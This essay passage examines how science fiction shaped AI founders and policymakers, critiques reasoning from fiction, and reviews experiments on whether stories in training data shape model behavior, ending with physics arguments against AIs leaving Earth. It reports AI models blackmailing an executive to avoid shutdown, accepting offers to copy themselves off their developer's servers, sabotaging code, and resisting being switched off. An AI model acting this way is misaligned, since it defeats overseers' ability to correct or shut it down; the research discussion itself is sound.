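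Yudkowsky's account is strong evidence because he wrote it only a few years after the event, long before he was well known, and he has worked on the subject ever since. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The sentence that struck him is also about transcendence, because it describes a world that humans can no longer understand.

However, the sentence appears to come from one of Vinge's notes on his stories, not from a story. If so, Yudkowsky got the idea from an argument that happened to be in a science fiction book. He writes that he grew up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a nonfiction book about scientists with extreme ambitions, and wanted to upload his mind and walk through his favorite fictional worlds. His instant agreement with Vinge also suggests that he was already drawn to the idea. Vinge gave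 Yudkowsky's enthusiasm a new focus, but Yudkowsky might have found much the same idea in Moravec or Good without *True Names*.

He borrowed the word "singularity" from the novels, and he also calls superintelligences "Powers", as Vinge does in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. At first he was sure that the Powers would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. By September 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but no longer thought this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". Even so, he wanted the singularity to happen, and he asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater. He has since argued that it would be, and that people should prevent such an outcome.

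So Yudkowsky drew three different conclusions about danger while keeping much the same picture of an incomprehensible mind. The picture seems to have determined what he thought about, but not whether he feared it. His Powers also remain in the physical world, where they might want people's atoms.

Others on the same mailing list disputed the picture that month. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity with Vinge himself, and Finney asked whether posthumans would be beyond human understanding. He called the usual comparison, that posthumans would be to us as we are to some lesser creature, an "attractive analogy". The participants all knew the fiction well but still disagreed.

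Vinge may have had an indirect effect on the AI industry through Yudkowsky. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing, because Yudkowsky thinks companies should not build such systems. Each link in this chain also had other causes, including money and recent advances in machine learning.

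### Company leaders and the Culture

Nearly every technology billionaire was influenced by a science fiction novel he read as a teenager, according to Nautilus. Its examples are Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* for Bill Gates, Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* for Google's Sergey Brin, and Banks's Culture series for Jeff Bezos. But Bezos was 23 when the first Culture novel appeared in 1987. He had already told a newspaper in 1982, as he finished high school, that he wanted to put millions of people into orbiting colonies. Banks may have given him a more detailed version of a future he already wanted.

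Elon Musk has referred to Banks more often. He named three of SpaceX's landing vessels after ships in the Culture novels, and in 2018 he called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described best, in a post on Twitter. Pintér says that science fiction has influenced Musk's and Bezos's investments in space, and Musk's work on AI and brain implants. The vessel names show only that Musk likes the books. The implants are somewhat better evidence of influence, since Musk adopted Banks's term "neural lace" for a mesh that connects a brain to a computer around the time he founded the implant company Neuralink. But engineers had already been working on brain-computer links for decades.

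At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, Musk used Banks's Culture novels to explain what he expected from AI and robotics. Fortune reported that he pointed out that money doesn't exist in the books and guessed that, with enough progress in both fields, it would "stop being relevant" in reality too. The remark doesn't show whether the novels led Musk to expect abundance or he was using them to illustrate a view he already held.

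Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ends his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* with Banks's *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture defeats a brutal empire at its own game. Amodei uses the story to suggest that fairness and cooperation tend to win in the long run. In January 2026 he opened another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says her one question for aliens would be how they survived their technological adolescence. In both essays, Amodei only mentions the story to introduce or illustrate a point that he argues for separately.

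Musk and Amodei both take from fiction the idea of a civilization that has survived the arrival of powerful technology. Neither appears to have publicly discussed the Sublime, or the passage in *Look to Windward* according to which an AI built without its makers' leanings departs as soon as it can. An AI company that believed this would expect its more neutral systems to disappear. When Musk and Amodei cite the Culture, they refer to the Minds that stay and look after people.

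### *Her* and the voice of ChatGPT

Altman's use of *Her* is better documented than most such cases. At a conference in San Francisco in September 2023, he called the film's idea of how people would talk to AI "incredibly prophetic" and said it had inspired OpenAI. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a fluent spoken conversation, and he posted the single word "her" on social media. He wrote on his blog the same day that the new voice mode felt like "AI from the movies".

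A week later Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha, said in a statement that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. She said he contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, and that one of the product's voices, Sky, sounded so much like her that her friends couldn't tell the difference. Altman replied that the voice belonged to another actress and that OpenAI had never meant it to resemble Johansson's. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hired the other actress months before Altman approached Johansson, and that the casting call had not asked for a voice like Johansson's.

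The post could have been a joke any executive might make for a launch. The request to Johansson is stronger evidence of the film's influence, because it came months before the demonstration and it is hard to explain why Altman would want her voice in particular if the film had not existed. Johansson says he thought her voice would comfort people who were uneasy about AI, which is another possible motive, but presumably he thought of her because audiences had already heard her as a comforting AI.

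If this is right, *Her* influenced a decision about how a product should sound. It is more doubtful that the film led OpenAI to build a talking assistant at all, because Apple had released Siri two years before the film and speech was an obvious next step for a chatbot. Similar products can also have different origins. The Ringer's *How Prophetic Was 'Her'?* (2023) compares the film with Replika, a companion app whose users sometimes fall in love with it. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, built the app after training a chatbot on the messages of a close friend who had died.

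Altman drew on the pleasant middle of the film and left out the end, where the AI companion leaves its user. A company advertising a companion probably wouldn't want to remind customers of that ending. Altman also doesn't seem to expect AI to leave. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that, so far, this was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and to use superintelligence. He borrowed the word "singularity" from Vinge but dropped Vinge's claim that nobody could see past it.

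### Two presidents at Camp David

The journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016) describes the best-known case in which a film about a computer changed government policy. In June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, in a meeting about other matters, Reagan retold the plot and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

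The evidence of influence is stronger here than in the other cases, because the film came first and prompted a specific question, and officials then acted on the answer. Still, the film may only have hastened a response that was coming anyway. The computer scientist Willis Ware had been warning about break-ins since 1967, and the screenwriters consulted him, so Reagan was in effect hearing an expert's warning. In the summer of 1983, the news also reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Any government would probably have responded to that within a few years.

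Reagan's directive dealt with hackers, not AI. Although *WarGames* features a machine that learns and spends most of the last act trying to launch missiles, the president focused on the film's depiction of poor computer security. An official may take a practical problem from a film and ignore its more speculative premise. Similarly, a president who watched *Her* might worry about lonely citizens and private data but give no thought to the operating systems' departure.

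The evidence that science fiction influenced Joe Biden is weaker. The Associated Press reported in October 2023, on the day he signed an executive order on AI, that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, the first of the two films about the Entity, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, a senior aide who saw the film with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

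Reed's sentence implies that Biden may well have been concerned already, and the dates suggest that he was. Biden met the heads of AI companies in May, two months before the film opened. On July 21, nine days after it opened, the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order. Reed also told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Those demonstrations were real, and the order told officials to develop guidance on labeling AI-generated content.

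The order also required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Such tests might have helped against something like the Entity, but experts had been proposing them for other reasons. At most, the film added to an existing worry. The only evidence of its influence is one quotation from an aide, and Biden does not seem to have credited the film with any.

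A more recent case is *AI 2027*, a story meant as a forecast, published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes month by month how AI systems might automate their own development, and in one of its two endings they kill nearly everyone. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it and worried about such things, but he did not attribute any decision to it. The AI systems in that ending take over the Earth and then expand into space, so this too is a story about superintelligence that stays rather than leaving humanity behind.

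### The campaign against killer robots

In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), political scientist Charli Carpenter examined the role of fiction in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that began in 2013. She studied the people who try to get policies adopted rather than the officials who sign them.

She found that references to films like *The Terminator* could attract journalists and lighten a conversation, but that campaigners also had to overcome the impression that their subject was science fiction. It is not obvious which effect was larger. Many of the campaigners' arguments would apply even if no film had ever shown such weapons. They asked whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian, as the laws of war require, and who would be responsible when it made a mistake.

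Pintér reports that in Young and Carpenter's survey of the American public, people who had watched frightening series such as the *Terminator* films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons than people who had watched hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that officials will think of different futures when a campaigner mentions "science fiction".

In the 2024 essay that ends with Banks, Amodei describes a problem the campaigners also have. He says that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes people take claims about AI less seriously, so he wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage. He would presumably say the same of a machine that leaves the physical universe. Leaders and officials who believed in such a future would have a reason to leave it out of their speeches, so their silence about transcendence is only weak evidence that they never think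 about it.

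## When a story counts as evidence about AI

Yudkowsky found his life's work in a book of Vinge's science fiction, and later wrote a well-known warning against arguing from such books. He calls the mistake generalization from fictional evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the name to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the mistake as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that somebody invented and selected to write fiction.

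Yudkowsky says in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Some defended the comparison by saying that nobody was claiming the films were true. He thinks a film can distort people's reasoning even if they don't believe it.

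### How a film distorts an argument

Authors choose events for their effect on an audience. Yudkowsky takes this point from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Such an extinction may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would be less fun to watch. Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for the error of judging a future plausible because it resembles an entertaining story.

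Yudkowsky thinks a careful viewer could not correct for this just by lowering the odds of anything dramatic, because a story also has to commit to details. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship and carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45% probability. Unlike a forecaster, a novelist can't say "I don't know" and has to choose the weapon and everything else, down to the color of a character's earrings. People then refer to all these details by a short label, such as "*The Matrix*", as if they were a single claim.

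The label also lets people skip the hardest part of forecasting, which is working out which possibilities deserve attention. Yudkowsky measures this in bits of evidence, each of which halves the range of possibilities. If it takes 100 bits to single out a future as specific as *The Matrix*, someone with 98 bits has narrowed the range to about four candidates. It makes sense to ask about the *Matrix* future in particular only after that narrowing. People who begin by asking whether AIs will keep humans in capsules have none of this evidence, but they treat the question as if they had most of it.

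A film can narrow a discussion of AI even when people reject it as a prediction. People who argue that the future won't be like *The Matrix* are still discussing armies of robots and who would win, rather than how many different kinds of mind an AI could have or how much the outcome depends on the way it starts out. Yudkowsky complains that journalists ask whether the future will be like *2001* or like the film *A.I.*, which leaves out every other possibility. Asking whether a superintelligence will destroy people or leave them also omits possibilities, since it might do neither.

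Yudkowsky also noticed that people cite films as if they were history. When he raised the possibility of a very smart AI, people asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They evidently didn't take the films as prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the war in the films. He once did this himself. Someone had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, as evidence that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to raise intelligence much. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was defending a person who did not exist. The only real fact was that Vinge had written him that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected to happen.

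The argument about evidence is sound, but the psychological claim is less certain. Yudkowsky reasons that if glimpsing a single word can shift people's estimates, a two-hour film could distort them far more. Experiments that merely reminded people of killer-robot films found no shift in average opinion, but they didn't measure the range of futures people considered, which is where he expects the damage. The Budapest students who named a film instead of describing a future fit his account better.

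### The ending of *Her* as a forecast

Treating the end of *Her* as a prediction means accepting at least five claims. In the table, each has a 70% chance of being true if the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Chance, given the claims above it | Chance that all the claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs surpass humans | 70% | 70% |
| They act together | 70% | 49% |
| They can run without human hardware | 70% | 34% |
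| They want to go | 70% | 24% |
| They harm no one in going | 70% | 17% |

The 70% is only an illustration, and whether these claims are plausible is a separate question. If each claim had a 90% chance, the whole ending would have a 59% chance, and at 50% each it would have a 3% chance. Adding a detail can never make the whole prediction more likely. In a film, though, details make events more convincing, which can lead to what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A viewer who has listened to Samantha say goodbye may find her departure easier to believe than the bare statement that AIs will someday leave, even though the film's version requires more things to be true.

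The calculation is easy to misuse. Anyone can make a forecast look improbable by splitting it into enough claims and giving each a modest probability. It is also easy to forget that each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true. AIs that already act together and no longer need anyone's hardware might be much more likely to want to go than AIs in general, so 70% might be too low for the fourth claim.

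If the film's ending has a 17% chance, the remaining 83% still includes other major outcomes. On the same numbers, there is about a 7% chance that the AIs leave and hurt people as they go, and another 10% chance that they surpass humans, act together and can do without human hardware, but don't want to leave. That last case probably deserves careful thought from anyone who finds the film reassuring.

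The same arithmetic applies to warnings about an AI takeover, which also depend on several claims. But AI systems could end up in charge in many different ways, and the chances of each add up. *The Terminator* describes only one of them. A fair comparison would be between two broad claims, such as "AIs take control" and "AIs stop dealing with people".

### What fiction can show

Fiction can still be useful in an argument. One reply to Yudkowsky is that a story shows an outcome is conceivable, which helps when people have overlooked a possibility. Someone who assumes that powerful machines must either obey people or fight them can learn from *Her* or *Golem XIV* that a machine might simply lose interest. This reply works less well for the transcendence in *Her*, where the software no longer needs matter to run. A writer can easily imagine a conversation about such software, but that doesn't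 show that anyone has imagined the software itself, let alone that it is possible.

A story can also expose a hidden assumption. Suppose someone says that machines which never harm humans will leave humans in charge. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines take control of the economy to keep humanity from harm. That claim is about what must follow from a rule, so a single coherent counterexample refutes it, even a fictional one. The story doesn't show how often real machines would behave this way.

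Some people defend stories as thought experiments. Vinge's sped-up dog is a good example because he changed only one thing, and anyone can vary it. Films usually change many things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them produces the ending. One remedy is to alter a single detail and see what else changes. If Samantha still needed a data center, she would have to keep anyone from turning it off after she left, and the peaceful farewell in *Her* would become a story about control. The ending therefore depends heavily on her no longer needing one, which is the claim Jonze explains least.

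*AI 2027*, the forecast that JD Vance read, is a harder case because its creators tried to choose likely events over exciting ones. That partly answers Bostrom's complaint. But they still had to follow a single line of events to each of their two endings, so Yudkowsky's complaint about details applies too.

### A defense of *The Terminator*

skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks people who warn about AI should stop denying that the danger resembles *The Terminator*. In a 2021 podcast, for example, the journalist Kelsey Piper had complained about science fiction in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". skluug points out that Skynet has no such loathing. In the first film, a character explains that it saw all people as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. That is close to researchers' own argument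 about why an AI might resist being switched off. The complaint fits *The Matrix* better, because one of its machines gives an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague.

According to skluug, *Terminator* and the real concern about AI share two premises: people may create AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. skluug accepts that the film's time travel is absurd and that some researchers expect AI to go wrong in other ways. skluug also accepts that the film's war is a roughly fair fight in which the machines never do anything especially clever, and says the real danger would be worse in this respect.

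skluug is right about Skynet's motive, and this is a good answer to anyone who says that researchers worry about something completely unlike the film. It doesn't make the film a reason to share their worry. skluug comes close to claiming that it does, by saying that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might. But Čapek's manufactured workers were already rebelling in 1920, before there were any electronic computers, and a rebellion gives writers a conflict. Such stories would probably exist even if the danger did not.

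Both of skluug's premises are true in *Her*. Samantha becomes more capable than any human, and her goals stop including Theodore, yet nobody dies. The difference between the two plots must come from something else, most likely whether the machine needs anything that people can take away. Skynet needs its operators not to unplug it, while Samantha ends up needing nothing from anyone. Comparing the two films is a fairly quick way to find this missing premise, but neither film can settle whether real systems would resemble Skynet or Samantha in this respect.

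skluug also has a practical argument. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how a comet struck Jupiter, two films about impacts came out, and work on asteroid threats won lasting political support. Perhaps *The Terminator* could do the same for AI. But the comet was real and in the news, so it is hard to know what the films added, and a film that wins support for a cause can still be a poor guide to the facts.

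### Why a film cannot refute a claim

The opposite mistake is to reject a claim because it sounds like a film. If screenwriters choose plots without regard to what will happen, an event's appearance in a film is not evidence for or against it. If they prefer dramatic events to likely ones, that might justify some extra doubt about dramatic events, but not dismissing them. People often make this mistake, and Kitzinger thinks it gives scientists an excuse to ignore the public's worries. skluug suspects that some advocates deny any resemblance to *The Terminator* mainly because the film seems silly. When they then describe machines exterminating humanity, listeners may reasonably wonder whether they are hiding something.

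A better test is to set the film aside and see what reasons remain. The claim that an AI might resist being switched off is still supported by the argument that it couldn't achieve its goals once it was off, and researchers can test present systems for the behavior. The claim that an AI might leave the physical world, as the AIs do in *Her*, has very little support outside the film. That lack of support is a good reason not to expect it, and would be even if the film didn't exist.

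### Stories as training data

Language models also learn from fiction, so a story about AI might help bring about what it describes. A model first learns to predict large amounts of text, including what people have written about AI. When a developer then tells it to act as an AI assistant, it may behave as those descriptions suggest an AI would. Researchers call this danger self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the developers' intentions.

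In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first controlled test of this idea. They trained several versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters) on about 550 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in difficult situations for one version and well for the other. Each version then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one. The machine-written documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions but not in the rest.

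The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. The bad examples made no difference on questions about situations they didn't cover. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with extra bad examples chose misaligned answers 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. When the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, the rate of misaligned answers on the covered questions rose to between 67% and 74%, and it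 was still above 40% after the assistant training.

It is unclear how much of this has to do with stories. The extra documents took six forms: research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. The last two are fiction, but Tice and colleagues don't give the share of text in each form. The filter was similarly broad, removing documents that mentioned OpenAI or large language models as well as those that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet.

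Stories alone improved behavior much less than the mixed documents did. In one set, the researchers rewrote public-domain fiction, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Another set contained nearly 29,000 stories about an admirable being with an invented name. In a LessWrong discussion of an earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers estimated that the long stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave as the mixed documents did. The rest was plot and scenery. A commenter there suspected that the mixed documents worked so well largely because they resembled the test questions.

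One science fiction passage that Tice and colleagues print is narrated by an AI that has escaped all human oversight. The AI considers dominating its makers, then decides that "a true transcendence" would require understanding its own purpose. The researchers used this passage as an example of good behavior, even though the AI is already free of human control and has not decided what to do next.

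The experiment has other limits. A small model choosing between two written answers is very different from a capable one acting in the world. Another critic in the same discussion argued that any AI with consistent goals would see the advantage of taking over, whatever it had read, but might not show this until it had the chance. The good examples also failed to protect the models when the researchers later trained them on bad medical or financial advice. All the main versions began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, says that follow-up work on this problem has had "modestly positive results" but isn't ready for use in commercial models.

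### Blackmail and bedtime stories

Anthropic has since tried something similar on much more capable models. In an earlier test, its researchers gave AI models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down, and models sometimes tried to blackmail him. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" when describing the risk to policymakers. The researchers therefore chose the plot for its effect, as a screenwriter would. But they didn't write the models' responses, so the test is evidence of what models do when placed in that story.

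Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. They think it most likely learned this expectation from science fiction. Part of their evidence is that the model misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When they trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with invented stories about admirable AIs, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior to between a third and three-quarters of its previous level, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

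Good stories therefore seem to help, but this doesn't prove that bad ones caused the problem, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. To test the cause, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without the science fiction. The researchers are also unsure what makes the stories work. Many showed characters handling criticism calmly or setting boundaries, but any stories about kind AIs might work as well. Another method, which used no fiction, trained the model on conversations in which Claude gave people thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas. It nearly eliminated the misbehavior with a tenth as much text as those 12,000 stories.

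Some news coverage was less careful. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) presented the suspicion as a finding. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quoted the company's broader phrase, "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which need not mean fiction. In its public summary, also called *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic attributes the behavior mostly to a gap in its safety training, which had covered chat but not tasks in which the model uses software tools. Good-story bias may have affected even the reporting on this research, since a machine corrupted by stories about evil robots makes a better headline than a gap in training data.

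The problem isn't solved. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. The remedy may also create distrust. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* points out that nothing else in the training text refers to the invented articles and stories, so a sufficiently capable model might notice this, conclude that its makers had planted them, and come to distrust its makers. That is speculation, but it would be hard to rule out by testing weaker models.

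*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, one of Kutasov's co-authors, is concerned about what happens when models begin to think of themselves as superhuman. This could make matters worse, because the text they learned from appears to portray superhuman AIs much more negatively than ordinary ones.

No published experiment seems to have tested what a model learns from departure stories. One question in *Alignment Pretraining* offers the AI a chance to copy itself to a server outside its developer's control, and the misaligned answer is to accept. Samantha, the AI in *Her*, fails by that standard because she and the other systems arrange their own exit without asking the company that made them. The story might still look like harmless training material because she is affectionate and hurts nobody on purpose. A model trained on it might learn to be gentle with lonely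 people or that an advanced AI doesn't need permission to leave.

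## Would a superintelligence leave or vanish

A few scientists have seriously predicted that advanced AIs will leave Earth. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose laboratories developed a neural network that Google and Apple later used in their phones, has been predicting this for about a decade. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he wrote that space is hostile to people but suits well-designed robots, and that it has far more resources than Earth's biosphere. He expected some AIs to stay interested in living things, "at least as long as they don't fully understand" them, but most to leave. They would build self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt and transform the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

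In a 2016 talk, he predicted trillions of such factories by 2050 and a colonized galaxy a few million years later. Futurism reported this under the headline *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, which left out the few million years.

Some people find the idea of such a departure comforting. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) saw no reason for violence between humans and AIs, because humans need a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet and AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, Bardi accepts that people and AIs now compete for land but thinks this is temporary. He suggests that AIs will find better energy in space and live apart from us, as forest and grass are separated by a treeline.

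Schmidhuber is right that most of the solar system's energy and material is away from Earth. That gives a superintelligence a reason to go into space, but not to give up the resources here. Oil companies that drill at sea don't abandon their wells on land. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he also said he expects AIs to have goals that partly conflict with human ones. He thinks the availability of physical resources will help determine which AIs become dominant.

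Jürgen Schmidhuber said in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* that he was not worried, because being replaced by something cleverer is the natural next step for mankind.

### Moravec's machines come back

The roboticist Hans Moravec described in more detail how superintelligent machines could end up on their own in space. Elon University's database of predictions preserves parts of an interview he gave to *Wired* in 1995. Companies would move robot factories to the asteroid belt, where minerals are plentiful and nobody regulates pollution or safety. A small "seed colony" could build everything else from local materials. At this stage, people would still control the factories through the companies. Then one company would go bankrupt and leave its research division in space without supervision. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining,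 superintelligent wildlife".

This wildlife would become more capable by competing for matter and energy. According to Elon University's record of the same interview, Moravec expected it to form a sphere of computing machinery "expanding outward toward Earth". He added, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." He hoped the takeover would be quick and painless. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, also took him to mean that AIs in space would leave the Earth alone only for a time.

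In this forecast, the machines' departure makes things worse because nobody can watch them develop. Someone who heard only the first half, in which they leave, might find it as reassuring as Bardi's treeline.

The first step, moving into space, no longer looks far-fetched. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports that SpaceX unveiled a satellite in June 2026 that would carry about 120 kilowatts of AI computing, and that the company planned a constellation of up to a million of them. These are a company's ambitions, and Ivliev warns that chip supply, launch pace and economics are all uncertain. If SpaceX succeeded, AI would be in space but would not have left humanity behind, since the satellites would orbit some 600 kilometers up and remain under their owner's control, as the factories are at the start of Moravec's story.

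### Smart's journey inward

The futurist John Smart predicts a departure in the opposite direction. *The transcension hypothesis*, his 2012 paper, proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilization moves into what he calls inner space, computing on ever smaller and denser scales until it reaches something like a black hole. Smart thinks this might be an ideal computer and a place where civilizations could merge. He compares this process to the growth of an embryo, in which many details vary but the main stages come in a fixed order. In his view, a civilization that stayed in ordinary space would be a rare developmental failure.

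This forecast is the closest to transcendence in fiction, but it isn't quite a departure story, because humans would go too. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) expects people to merge with their machines and travel inward with them, much as humans do in "The Last Question". He also expects machine life to be more ethical than biological life, but concedes that little science exists to prove or disprove such beliefs.

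Smart offers his hypothesis partly as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy old enough for one to have spread across it many times over. If advanced civilizations all go inward, we should see no sign of them. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) traces this kind of answer to the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who suggested in 1933 that older civilizations had turned into a "superreason" with nearly godlike powers. He calls the modern versions a "vague family of scenarios".

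A quiet sky is weak evidence for any of them, because we would also see one if nobody else existed. Smart proposes better tests. He predicts that a civilization's radio leakage should stop reliably as it passes through its singularity, though astronomers would have to find a civilization before they could observe this. He also predicts that planets with signs of life should be scarcer in the inner part of the galaxy's habitable region, because the older civilizations there would already have disappeared.

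Explanations of this type also need every civilization to do the same thing. Ćirković counts that against a theory when the civilizations act independently, for example, if each had to destroy itself in its own nuclear war. Smart answers that a law of development makes them all go inward. Without such a law, exceptions matter a great deal. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) accepts that most civilizations might choose not to expand, but points out that those that did would end up with nearly all the universe's resources.

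Ivliev adds that a civilization could do both, keeping most of its computing at home while sending out small probes as backups. He argues that a backup is worthwhile if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization living in one place, *V* is the value it puts on surviving, and *c* is the cost of the backup. Since *c* would be tiny for an advanced civilization, even a small risk would justify some expansion. The argument depends on the backup working and the civilization caring about survival, but a superintelligence with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to care.

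### What a mind has to run on

In all these forecasts, the machines still obey physics. Even the bodiless minds in Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) are programs running on atoms. He estimated that the solar system, including the Earth, has about 10<sup>56</sup> atoms, and that if every 100 of them stored one bit, they could hold 10<sup>30</sup> cities of a million simulated people each.

Samantha's departure in *Her* is different because she gives up matter altogether. The physicist Rolf Landauer identified one obstacle to this in 1961. A bit of memory can be in either of two states, and erasing it puts it in one particular state whichever it was in before. The lost information has to show up somewhere as disorder, which means that the computer must release heat into its surroundings. The minimum is

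energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, around 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. At Landauer's minimum, that could erase about 3.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> bits every second. Real chips use thousands of times more energy per bit, so a superintelligence could become far more efficient without breaking any physical law. If it cut the power use of Colossus 2 by a factor of a million, it would need only 946 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, but no gain in efficiency would bring the figure to zero.

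The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, so in deep space, at about 2.7 kelvins, it is roughly a hundredth of what it is in a warm room. This is why some researchers have suggested that advanced civilizations might sleep until the universe gets colder, although others dispute the thermodynamics. A computer that never erases anything has, in principle, no minimum energy use per step. Engineers call this reversible computing.

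Even a reversible computer has to be made of something, though. *On Eating the Sun*, a 2025 blog post, describes a limit worked out by the physicist Seth Lloyd, under which a computer's maximum number of operations per second is proportional to its energy, including the energy in its mass. A computer with no mass or energy could therefore perform no operations, while a one-kilogram computer could perform up to about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> per second.

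Another suggestion is that a mind could move into extra dimensions, as the Gzilt do in *The Hydrogen Sonata*. In *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Gato-Rivera (2005) discusses "brane world" theories, in which our universe is embedded in a larger space with more dimensions, and thinks they open up enormous possibilities for alien travel. No experiment has found such dimensions. In the usual versions of these theories, the particles that make up atoms and light are confined to our three dimensions and only gravity spreads into the others, so a mind made of ordinary particles could not leave.

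A superintelligence might discover physics that we don't know. But unknown physics could just as easily add obstacles as remove them, so the possibility gives no particular reason to expect a superintelligence to leave. The calculation about the ending of *Her* included the claim that the AIs can run without human hardware. AIs could plausibly do that if they owned their own factories and power stations, but the film's ending requires them to run without any hardware, which nothing in known physics supports.

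### The price of a little sunlight

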